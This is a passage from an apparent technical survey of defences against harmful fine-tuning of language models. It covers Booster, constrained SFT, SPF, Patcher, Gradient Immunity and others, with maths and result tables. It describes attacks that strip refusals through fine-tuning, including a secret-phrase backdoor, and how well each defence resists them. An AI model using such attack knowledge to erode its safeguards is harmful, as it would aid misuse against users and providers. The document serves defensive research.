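$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \parallel \mu_f(x)\big)$$

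The sum runs over prompts that occur in both the safety data and the customer's data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is the share of the safety data with prompt $x$, and the divergence compares the safety answers $\hat{\mu}$ with the customer's answers $\mu_f$. A prompt that makes up 1% of the safety data and has a divergence of 5 adds $0.05\lambda$ to the limit.

If the customer's data and the safety data have no prompts in common, the sum is zero and safety does not worsen the customer's results, however large $\lambda$ is. If the customer is an attacker whose harmful prompts also occur in the safety data, the limit is high, so the model may fail to learn the harmful answers, as the provider intends. This is encouraging, but it rests on strong assumptions: log-probabilities must stay within fixed bounds, the model must be able to give the right answers to all the prompts at once, and training must find the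 exact minimum. In a real model all the prompts share the same weights, so fine-tuning on database queries can damage refusals even though the two sets of prompts do not overlap.

The other kind of constraint keeps the weights within a radius $\epsilon$ of the aligned model. If the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance inside that radius, then

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_{\text{aligned}}) + L_s\,\epsilon$$

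With $L_s = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the safety loss rises by at most 0.5. No safety data are necessary, but nobody knows $L_s$ in advance, and where the loss is steep the radius must be tiny. For the task, Chen and colleagues assume that the loss does not curve too sharply, and derive

$$G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_{\text{aligned}}) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'_f}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model and $L'_f$ limits the curvature. The improvement on the right is what a single step of length $\|g\|/L'_f$ would achieve, so the result can only hold in general if a step that long fits inside the radius.

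All of these are upper limits on how bad the outcome can be under the assumptions, and they don't prove that every method has to trade safety against performance. A small rise in the safety loss also doesn't guarantee that the model will behave safely, and a model may become harmful without any change in its measured distance from the aligned model.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, as a stand-in for safety training. Substitute data preserved this training better when it was more like Orca. Task performance fell least when they fine-tuned the model on code, which shares few prompts with Orca. Penalising distance between weights kept the loss on Orca low but limited learning of the new task more than penalising the safety loss did. None of these experiments involved refusals, so they support the theory as an account of forgetting in general.

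### Constrained SFT: holding the first tokens most tightly

If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a penalty could hold those tokens tightly and leave the rest almost free. Qi and colleagues built such a penalty, which they call constrained SFT. For each token of a training answer, let $r$ be the probability the current model gives it divided by the probability the aligned model gives it. The loss on the token at position $t$ is

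$$\ell_t = \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\left(1 + r^{-\beta_t}\right)$$

in place of the ordinary $-\ln \pi_\theta$. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength at that position.

To see how it works, differentiate. The aligned model is fixed, so $\nabla \ln r = \nabla \ln \pi_\theta$, and

$$\nabla \ell_t = \frac{2}{\beta_t}\cdot\frac{-\beta_t\, r^{-\beta_t}}{1+r^{-\beta_t}}\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta = -\frac{2}{1+r^{\beta_t}}\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta$$

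The ordinary gradient is $-\nabla \ln \pi_\theta$, so constrained SFT multiplies it by a weight of $2/(1+r^{\beta_t})$. Before training, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, the weight shrinks:

| $r$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

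Suppose the aligned model gives a compliant token a probability of 0.001. With $\beta = 2$, the weight on that token's gradient has fallen by 98% by the time its probability reaches 0.01, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning the gradient would still be almost at full strength. If a token becomes less likely than in the aligned model, its weight rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2, so training raises its probability more strongly.

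Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They compared this with using the same $\beta$ at every position on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ASR column gives the attack success rate after training on 100 harmful examples, and the other columns give performance after training on two harmless tasks.

| $\beta$ | ASR | Database queries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
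| Ordinary SFT | 88.9% | 99.1 | 41.7 |
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 99.1 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 98.6 | 34.8 |
| 2 throughout | 0.5% | 92.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 98.5 | 37.4 |

A strong uniform constraint gave the safest model, but its maths score fell far below the 25.5 it had before fine-tuning. The model still handled database queries quite well under the same constraint. Concentrating the constraint at the start of each response gave nearly as much safety and kept most of the gain in maths from fine-tuning.

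It also worked against less direct attacks. ASR fell from 79.5% to 8.1% when the fine-tuning examples taught the model to be absolutely obedient, and from 90.9% to 10.9% when they taught it to comply only if the prompt contained a secret phrase (a backdoor).

Some of the protection comes from warming up the learning rate. The weight is 1 before training, so the first steps are as dangerous as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, ASR reached 29.1% after constrained SFT on the harmful examples. Warm-up alone didn't help ordinary fine-tuning on those examples, where ASR was 89.4%. When the training data were harmless database queries, however, warm-up alone cut ASR from 15.4% to 3.3%, close to the 3.2% for constrained SFT with warm-up. A provider worried mainly about innocent customers could get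 much of the benefit by changing only the learning-rate schedule.

The constrained SFT paper also proposes training a model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, and the two methods are easy to confuse. The second method adds examples to the safety training before the customer's run, whereas constrained SFT changes the loss during the run. Later papers use the name DeepAlign for either method. Zhang and colleagues describe the constrained loss under that name in their text but give the formula for the added examples in a table. Combining the two methods did not consistently improve on constrained SFT alone.

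### Constrained SFT and Lisa compared

In February 2026, Goel and colleagues reported how well these defences worked against purely harmful data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had raised the attack success rate (ASR) to about 97% for all five of their models.

| Model | Constrained SFT | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 5.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.7% | 67.3% |
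| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 14.0% | 68.2% |

A fixed penalty can therefore withstand a heavy attack. Constrained SFT also did well on other sets of harmful prompts. On HarmBench, its average harmful score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa's poor result makes sense because its reference point moves. When all the examples in the customer's phase are harmful, only the refusals pull the model back.

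However, the fine-tuning file contained no ordinary task, so that table doesn't measure how much the defence would hinder an honest customer's model from learning one. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from changing at all would have scored just as well.

On mixed files the order can reverse. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HS averaged 13.9 with Lisa and 17.8 with constrained SFT, with the same accuracy. With film reviews and 10% harmful data, Lisa had an HS of 18.7 and an FA of 95.0%, compared with 29.3 and 87.8% for constrained SFT. Constrained SFT may lose accuracy here because film-review answers are a single word, so the opening tokens it holds tightly are all that the customer wants to teach. The ranking also varies between models. On Gemma-2-9B with maths problems, HS was 32.2 with Lisa, worse than the 27.3 with no defence, and 13.7 with constrained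 SFT.

Liu and colleagues also measured the cost of each method when training all the weights of the model:

| Method | Extra data | Hours | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | None | 0.19 | 97 GB |
| Surgery | Refusals and harmful answers | 0.24 | 102 GB |
| Constrained SFT | None | 0.28 | 114 GB |
| Lisa | Refusals | 0.42 | 148 GB |

Lisa has to store and compare a second copy of every weight it trains, which takes a lot of time and memory when all the model's weights are trained. With LoRA, where Lisa compares only the small matrices, Huang and colleagues measured 8% more time and 3 GB more memory. A service that already uses LoRA therefore has little reason to choose between Lisa and constrained SFT based on time or memory. Constrained SFT looks like the better choice against a customer who uploads mostly harmful data, but Lisa sometimes does better when a careless customer's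 file contains a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones.

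## Training the model beforehand so that harmful data moves it less

Constrained SFT and Lisa both work during the customer's fine-tuning run, so they add overhead to every job. The provider could instead intervene once, during alignment, to try to produce a model that harmful examples hardly change. Every customer's run would then start from this model and use ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The main attraction is that the defence adds little computing time. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that added about 1.3 hours to the alignment stage of Llama-2-7B but left a customer's run at six minutes. Spread over a thousand customers, the extra time is less than five seconds each. The provider also doesn't need to read customers' data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy rules or contracts may stop a provider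 from inspecting uploaded files, and that a provider who discovers the damage afterwards may not know which examples caused it.

The provider has to set this protection before it knows what share of the customer's data is harmful, how many steps the fine-tuning will run or what learning rate it will use. Nguyen and colleagues call such protection static and warn that it may fail against long runs or high learning rates. The provider would have to repeat the alignment stage to strengthen the protection for one suspicious customer, and must also repeat it for each new base model.

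### Booster: penalising the fall in harmful loss

Booster simulates a very small attack at every step of alignment and trains the model so that the attack achieves little. Let $f$ be the loss on refusals and $h$ the harmful loss, which the provider computes on its own set of harmful questions and answers. An attacker's training moves the weights against the gradient of $h$. Booster takes one such step, of fixed length $\alpha$:

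$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}$$

The regulariser is the amount by which the harmful loss falls over that step, so the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[\,h(\theta) - h(\theta')\,\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose one harmful step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.4 in an unhardened model and from 2.0 to 1.9 in a hardened one. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 3.0 for the unhardened model and 0.5 for the hardened one. The hardened model is no less likely to refuse at the start, but the same step lowers its loss by a sixth as much. If the loss kept falling at that rate, six steps would bring it down to 1.4, so this kind of hardening slows an attack but doesn't rule it out.

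Over a short step, the loss falls by roughly $\alpha$ times the length of the harmful gradient. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the invented falls correspond to gradients of length 6 and 1. Booster therefore shrinks the large gradients that harmful examples have in an ordinary aligned model.

The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, because changing $\theta$ also changes the direction of the simulated step. These are very expensive to compute in a large model. Huang and colleagues leave them out and use

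$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\Big(\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda\big[\nabla h(\theta_t) - \nabla h(\theta_t')\big]\Big)$$

This loses little when $\alpha$ is small. The simulated step points in the direction of steepest descent, so turning it slightly barely changes how far the loss falls.

At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It computes the safety gradient $\nabla f$ on a batch of refusals.
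2. It computes the harmful gradient $\nabla h$ on a batch of harmful answers.
3. It moves the weights a distance $\alpha$ against the harmful gradient and computes that gradient again on the same batch.
4. It puts the weights back and takes the combined step.

Booster needs three forward and backward passes per training step, compared with one in ordinary alignment. Huang and colleagues trained on 5,000 refusals for 20 epochs in batches of 10, which took 10,000 steps, so Booster needed 30,000 passes.

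The objective has a loophole because the penalty measures only the fall in harmful loss. A model that already gives harmful answers fluently has little left to learn, so it also scores well. Take a harmful loss of $2(w-1)^2$ in a single weight $w$, with the aligned model at $w = 0$. The harmful gradient is −4 there and −3 after a simulated step of 0.25. The penalty's gradient is the difference, −1, so training on it pushes $w$ towards 1, where the attacker wants it. Only the safety gradient pushes the other way. With billions of weights, training can also lower the penalty in other ways, such as by moving the model to a region where the harmful loss is high but nearly level, and the loss on refusals should steer it there. But the loophole may have some effect in practice. When Huang and colleagues attacked a hardened model, its harmful loss started lower than that of an ordinary aligned model,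 but fell slowly and was the higher of the two after 2,000 steps.

### How well Booster works

In the main experiment, the attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a mixture of film reviews and harmful answers. The provider's harmful examples differed from the attacker's but came from the same distribution. "Ordinary" in the table means a model aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone.

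| Harmful ratio | HS, ordinary | HS, Booster | FA, ordinary | FA, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 81.5 | 92.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 4.8 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 14.2 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 25.5 | 92.9 | 93.4 |

Booster removed most of the damage at low ratios of harmful data and rather less at 20%. It did not reduce accuracy on the customer's task, and when the customer's file contained no harmful data, it raised accuracy by 11 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary alignment overfits to the refusals, so that the model starts refusing harmless requests, and that Booster's penalty happens to prevent this.

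Protection also weakened as the file grew. With 10% harmful data, HS rose from 3.8 for a file of 500 examples to 50.9 for a file of 2,500, compared with a rise from 13.6 to 75.3 for ordinary alignment. A larger file means both more harmful examples and more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Booster also worked well on other models. At a ratio of 10%, it reduced HS from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen-2-7B. It clearly failed on AlpacaEval, the set of general instructions, where HS was 36.7 with Booster and 40.7 without. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test and got similar scores of 36.9 and 39.5. One reason may be that general instructions resemble harmful questions more closely than film reviews do. Another may be that both teams trained on AlpacaEval for 100 epochs and on the other tasks for 20.

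A provider also has to choose the settings carefully, because a bad choice is worse than no defence. These are harmful scores on film reviews at a ratio of 10%, where ordinary alignment gives 33.7:

| Setting | Values tried | HS |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0.1, 20, 50, 100 | 25.6, 5.2, 23.4, 77.2 |
| Step length $\alpha$ | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 4.7, 8.3, 72.4, 78.0 |
| Harmful examples held by the provider | 10, 20, 50, 100 | 61.0, 54.0, 5.1, 2.3 |

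Huang and colleagues think that a very large $\lambda$ keeps the model from learning its refusals properly, and that a very long step no longer resembles an attacker's training. The loophole could also contribute, since a large $\lambda$ gives more weight to a term that training can satisfy by lowering the harmful loss. Accuracy on film reviews was still 93.6% at $\lambda = 100$, so the problem did not show up in that score.

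More encouragingly, 50 harmful examples were enough. However, two of the paper's tables give different harmful scores, 8.3 and 4.0, for the same configuration with all 5,000 examples, so differences of a few points between settings probably mean little.

### Antibody: a flat region of the harmful loss

Antibody, the two-stage defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, arrives at almost the same training step from a different direction. They want the aligned model to sit where the harmful loss is flat, meaning that no small change of weights would lower it much. Their measure of sharpness is

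$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = h(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} h(\phi)$$

which is the furthest the harmful loss could fall anywhere within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Among the models that make this as small as possible, they look for the one with the lowest loss on refusals. Nobody can search the whole neighbourhood, so they estimate the minimum with a single normalised step along the harmful gradient. The sharpness then becomes Booster's penalty, with $\rho$ in place of $\alpha$.

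What differs is the penalty strength. At each step, the program looks for the update closest to the ordinary alignment gradient $g = \nabla f$ that still reduces sharpness by a required amount $a_t$. Writing $s$ for the gradient of the sharpness, the answer is $g + \lambda_t s$, with

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a_t - s\cdot g}{\|s\|^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with $s = (0, 2)$ and $a_t = 1$. If the alignment gradient is $(2, 1)$, then $s \cdot g = 2$, which is more than the required 1, so $\lambda_t = 0$ and the program takes a plain alignment step. If the alignment gradient is $(2, -1)$, following it would make the harmful loss sharper. Then $\lambda_t = (1+2)/4 = 0.75$ and the update becomes $(2, 0.5)$, which reduces sharpness by exactly the required amount. If $\lambda_t$ is held constant, the update is the same as Booster's.

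With the adaptive strength, the provider doesn't have to search for $\lambda$, but it didn't improve safety in the one comparison available. On maths problems with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B had an HS of 13.0 with the flatness term alone and 9.1 with Booster. This may be because the required reduction is too small. Nguyen and colleagues set $a_t$ to a step size $\xi$ times $\|s\|^2$, which turns the formula into $\max(0,\ \xi - s\cdot g/\|s\|^2)$. If $\xi$ is as small as a typical learning rate, $\lambda_t is close to zero unless the two gradients conflict, and when they do, it is only slightly larger than needed to cancel the conflict.

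Antibody's alignment stage has another term, which trains refusals directly under attack. The program takes the same simulated harmful step, to weights $\theta'$, and there computes the loss on generic refusals $y_r$ to the harmful prompts $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_r \mid x)$$

It then applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. The refusal term slows the model's loss of refusals, while the flatness term slows its learning of harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal term because Antibody down-weights suspicious examples during the customer's run using the model's own probability of refusing, which works only while the model still tends to refuse. With the weighting already in place, the refusal term reduced HS from 4.4 to 1.2 and raised maths accuracy from 13.8% to 15.1%. Their comparison adds the parts cumulatively,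 so it doesn't measure the effect of the refusal term alone.

### Vaccine and RepNoise: hardening the representations

Two earlier methods work on the model's internal representations instead of its weights. Vaccine starts from the embedding drift that some of the same researchers had observed in attacked models, and trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its internal vectors. For the output $z_l$ of each attention layer, the program computes the gradient of the loss on refusals with respect to $z_l$ and adds a disturbance of fixed length $\rho$ in that direction:

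$$\tilde z_l = z_l + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{z_l} f}{\|\nabla_{z_l} f\|}$$

At each training step, Vaccine finds the small shift in the model's representations that would damage the refusals most. It then runs the refusals through the shifted model and trains on the result, so each step takes two passes. It needs no harmful answers. It assumes that an attack will shift the representations by no more than about $\rho$, and that a model trained to resist the worst small shift will also resist the attack's shift.

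RepNoise pushes the model's representations of harmful answers towards random Gaussian noise by penalising the statistical difference between the two. The aim is to leave no harmful knowledge for later training to recover. This assumes that the customer's fine-tuning can't rebuild what the noise replaced. Huang and colleagues doubt that, because fine-tuning on harmful data can reshape those representations again under some conditions.

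Their comparison, on film reviews with 10% harmful data, favours Booster by a wide margin:

| Alignment method | HS | FA | Hours for alignment | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 33.7 | 93.1 | 0.54 | 49 GB |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 93.7 | 1.06 | 51 GB |
| RepNoise | 32.1 | 93.0 | 2.69 | 72 GB |
| Booster | 8.3 | 93.2 | 1.86 | 58 GB |

Developers tend to get good results from their own method, but three of Booster's five developers also wrote the Vaccine paper, so they presumably knew how to run Vaccine. It did better than Booster on maths problems, with an HS of 3.7 compared with 6.4. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't reproduce that advantage. In their tests at a ratio of 20%, Vaccine made almost no difference on maths (an HS of 23.6, compared with 23.9 for ordinary alignment) and did worse than ordinary alignment on film reviews (44.2 compared with 36.3).

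### Simulating longer attacks

Booster's penalty covers only a single step, while a customer's fine-tuning run may take thousands. TAR, a method for making a model's safeguards resistant to tampering, addresses this by simulating a longer attack. An inner loop trains a copy of the model on harmful data, and an outer loop updates the real model so that copies trained this way stay safe throughout the attack. The published settings use 64 inner steps and simulated attackers with different learning rates, so the defence relies on a real attacker behaving roughly like one of them.

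The expense is the difficulty, because TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the real model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper from June, proposes a cheaper way to simulate even longer attacks. Its method, Patcher, trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, which the paper calls an attack vector $\delta$. It then trains the real model to refuse both with and without that change:

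$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,f(\theta+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(\theta)$$

Patcher's method resembles Antibody's refusal term, but it simulates 300 attack steps instead of one. It reuses each attack vector for 1,000 updates, so 15 rounds take 4,500 simulated steps. Computing a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

The Patcher experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The base model was first trained to follow instructions, then aligned with each method. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table gives the attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts, and the time and memory each alignment method needed.

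| Alignment method | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% | 1.00 | 35 GB |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% | 1.33 | 36 GB |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% | 3.32 | 54 GB |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 2.50 | 71 GB |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 2.25 | 44 GB |

Patcher cut the success rate by more than half on every set, while none of the older methods beat ordinary alignment. Booster's failure here is surprising given its results with LoRA, especially since the researchers searched for its best settings. Training all the weights probably moves the model well outside the small neighbourhood in which Booster protects it.

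TAR's result is harder to interpret. The researchers limited it to 250 outer updates to match the others' training budget. For Llama-3-8B, where they ran out of memory, they used the model TAR's developers had released. Its success rate after the attack was lower than with ordinary alignment on AdvBench (80.8% versus 90.7%) and HEx-PHI, but higher on BeaverTails.

The length of the simulated attack clearly mattered. Patcher gave little protection with 50 steps, improved quickly up to 300, and gained less after that. The paper offers a theoretical reason. Suppose the real attack takes $T_{\text{test}}$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ and the simulated one takes $T_{\text{train}}$. The relative error in the gradient that the defender trains with is then at most about

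$$\eta\,\big[\,M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\,\big]$$

where $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful loss and the refusal loss, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. However, with a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 simulated steps to 300 reduces that term by only 13%, which hardly accounts for so large an improvement. The bound also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate.

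Patcher's protection depended heavily on the attacker's data. When the harmful examples came from Toxic-DPO, which was not used in Patcher's training, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary alignment. Reusing the attack vector also made the model somewhat less safe. Using a new vector every 200 updates lowered the success rate on AdvBench after the BeaverTails attack to 8.8%, half the figure in the table.

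Patcher was designed for open-weight models, where the attacker can train every weight. Its advantage largely disappeared with LoRA, the method hosted services favour. At the same learning rate, its success rate with LoRA was close to those of Booster and ordinary alignment. Its accuracy on maths also fell, from 29.6% with full fine-tuning to 16.6% with LoRA at rank 32, and Booster's fell further. Patcher's developers suggest that a model trained to resist small changes in its weights may also resist useful ones, and LoRA can make only a restricted kind of change. The lost accuracy is a serious concern for providers, although it doesn't match earlier experiments, in which models hardened with Booster learned their tasks slightly better than ordinary models.

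### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine disturbs representations and Booster disturbs weights, so a provider could use both, as Huang and colleagues did in 2024. They aligned models with only 500 refusals, a tenth of the usual number, and attacked them with film-review files of five sizes. The average HS was 62.1 with Vaccine, 45.1 with Booster and 41.2 with both. Accuracy was 0.7 points lower with both than with Booster alone.

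Akram and colleagues introduced VaccineBooster in September 2026. It replaces the safety gradient in Booster's update with the one that Vaccine computes from disturbed representations. Each step takes about four passes. The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B for three epochs, trained it for one epoch on 500 examples, all harmful, and then asked it ten harmful questions. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answers; lower scores mean safer content.

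| Method | Moderation score | Refusals out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 3 |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 5 |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 2 |

On these figures, the combination makes the answers less harmful but the model refuses less often. Akram and colleagues read this as a trade-off that a provider could adjust for each product, but acknowledge that they have little evidence for it. A second run of the same VaccineBooster configuration gave four refusals instead of two, and the difference between two and five is not statistically significant. They had no undefended model for comparison and didn't measure performance on a customer's task.

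Their results also call for caution because they set Booster's penalty strength, $\lambda$, to 0.001, whereas Huang and colleagues used 5 and found that even 0.1 gave only modest protection. The Booster-only model may therefore have differed little from an ordinary aligned one. The 2024 experiment is better evidence on whether the two methods complement each other. It suggests a small gain from combining them, which requires an extra pass at every step.

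### Gradient Immunity: blocking the gradient inside the model

All of these methods train the model to react less to harmful examples. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) adds a fixed component after the model's last layer that stops such examples from changing the weights at all. The component checks whether the model's internal vector for each example looks like those of known harmful examples. If it does, the component lets the model's output through as usual but blocks the gradient on its way back, so the layers before it learn nothing from that example.

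To set up the check, the provider runs its own harmful examples through the model and finds the directions that their vectors don't use. A matrix $W$ picks out the part of any vector $v$ that lies in those directions, and the component computes

$$r(v) = \frac{\|vW\|}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose vectors have two entries and all the known harmful ones are nonzero only in the first. Then $W$ keeps only the second entry. A known harmful vector $(1, 0)$ has a ratio of 0, a new harmful vector $(1, 0.1)$ has a ratio of about 0.1, and a harmless vector $(1, 1)$ has a ratio of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.2, the component would block the first two and let the third train the model. In the experiments, the provider sets the threshold at the highest ratio among its own harmful examples so that the component blocks all of them.

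The team attacked Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with about 100 harmful examples from each of three datasets. With the component in place, the attack success rate was the same before and after the attack in all six cases. On BeaverTails, Llama's rate stayed at 3.5%, while it rose to 78% without a defence, 43.5% with Booster and 7% with Antibody. Antibody was presumably used without its example weights, because the attacker controls the training run. RepNoise damaged the models' writing so badly in three of the six cases that the team reported no score for those cases.

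The perfect result follows almost directly from the test's design. The provider's harmful examples covered everything in the attacker's file, and for two of the datasets they were the same 100 examples. The component blocked every gradient, so the attack changed nothing. This shows that the mechanism works when it detects the harmful data, but not how often it would detect a real attacker's data. New harmful examples from BeaverTails tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, which is promising, but harmful examples that get past the threshold gradually change the representations the check relies on.

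Harmless data that resembles harmful data can be lost too. On two of the datasets, all the harmless examples passed. On BeaverTails, only 79% passed with Qwen and 69% with Llama, so a customer with similar data could lose up to a third of it without knowing. Collecting more harmful examples doesn't necessarily help, because their vectors eventually span every direction, leaving no distinct ones for $W$ to pick out.

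Huang and colleagues designed the component for models with mostly public weights, and have to assume that an attacker can't easily remove it. A hosted service meets that condition because customers have no access to the weights. But a provider who runs the training program can also block or shrink the gradients of suspicious examples during training, and can change its rule for doing so whenever a new kind of attack appears.

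## Removing or down-weighting harmful gradients during the customer's run

A hosted service computes every gradient itself, so it can inspect each update before applying it and adjust it based on the examples in the batch. The training program can remove the part of the combined update that would weaken refusals, or give suspicious examples less weight before combining their gradients. Both methods require the provider to identify harmful directions or examples and do extra computation on every run.

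### Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF)

Zhang and colleagues built SPF on their findings that a few directions make up most of the safety gradient, and that one refusal is enough to estimate them. At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It computes the task gradient $g_u$ on a batch from the customer's file.
2. It computes the safety gradient $g_s$ on a single harmful question paired with a refusal.
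3. It takes the dot product $g_s \cdot g_u$. If this is zero or positive, a small step should not raise the safety loss, and the program uses $g_u$ unchanged.
4. If the dot product is negative, the program arranges both gradients into matrices that match the model's weight matrices. It finds the $k$ main directions of each safety matrix by singular value decomposition, and removes everything in the task matrix that lies in those directions.
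5. It updates the weights with what remains.

With the $k$ main directions as the columns of a matrix $U_k$, the removal in step 4 is

$$G = G_u - U_k U_k^\top G_u$$

The two-weight batch had an average gradient of (0.9, −0.31) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). Their dot product is −0.31, so they conflict. Removing the part of the average gradient along (0, 1) leaves (0.9, 0). The filtered step doesn't change the safety loss, whereas the unfiltered step raises it by $0.31\eta$. The filtered step also lowers the loss on a benign example by $0.9\eta$ instead of $0.869\eta$.

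With real weight matrices, the method removes more than the conflict. Suppose the safety and task gradients for one matrix are

$$G_s = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_u = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the −2 conflicts with safety. But the main direction of $G_s$ is its second row, so SPF deletes the whole second row of $G_u$, including the 5, which had no effect on the safety loss. SPF removes little of the gradient if $k$ is small. With $k = 10$ and 4,096 rows, it removes about 0.24% of a typical gradient's squared size, if the removed directions are unrelated to the customer's task. Zhang and colleagues make that assumption when they prove that SPF barely slows learning. Their own finding that task and safety gradients tend to conflict casts some doubt on it, although the measured accuracy suggests that little is lost in practice.

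The test in step 3 is also coarser than the removal in step 4, because it sums the dot products over the whole model. If one layer contributes +5 and another −4, the total is +1, so the update passes unchanged despite the conflict in the second layer.

### How far safety can drift under SPF

A step perpendicular to the safety gradient can still raise the safety loss, because the loss curves. If $M_s$ limits that curvature and $g_t$ is the gradient after filtering, Zhang and colleagues show that one step raises the safety loss by at most

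$$\frac{M_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\|g_t\|^2$$

Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the limit for each step to a quarter. Adding up $T$ steps, they find that the expected rise over a whole run is at most

$$M_s\,\eta\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta_T)\big] + \frac{M_s M_u\,\eta^3}{2}\,T\sigma^2$$

where $M_u$ limits the curvature of the task loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between batches. Take an invented curvature limit of 100 and the learning rate of 0.00002 that they used. If the task loss falls by 1 over the run, the first term allows the safety loss to rise by only 0.002.

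The published noise term looks too small because one step of the proof treats the gradient of a batch as the gradient over all the data. Correcting this adds $M_s\eta^2T\sigma^2/2$ to the limit. The extra term also shrinks as the learning rate does, so the conclusion still holds.

Two of the assumptions matter more. The first is that the removed directions contain the entire safety gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten main directions hold 85% of the safety gradient's squared norm, and the remaining 15% is a gradient about 39% as long as the original. The filter doesn't remove updates that conflict with this remainder, so they can raise the safety loss in proportion to $\eta$, which is much larger than $\eta^2$ when $\eta$ is small.

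The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the filtered gradient is (2, −1), so their dot product is zero. If AdamW rescales the filtered gradient to (1, −1), the dot product becomes −1 and the update conflicts with the safety gradient again. The bound is therefore a reason to expect little drift, but the evidence that SPF works has to come from experiments.

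### SPF's results and cost

Zhang and colleagues trained three models for 5 epochs with a batch size of 64. Their safety example paired a question about how to bypass safety checks with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before training and after training with SPF on each kind of data.

| Model | Before | 100 harmful examples | Maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
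| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples had raised all three models above 95%. With SPF, they ended at almost exactly their starting levels. Maths scores were within 0.2 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning, and database-query scores were within 0.5.

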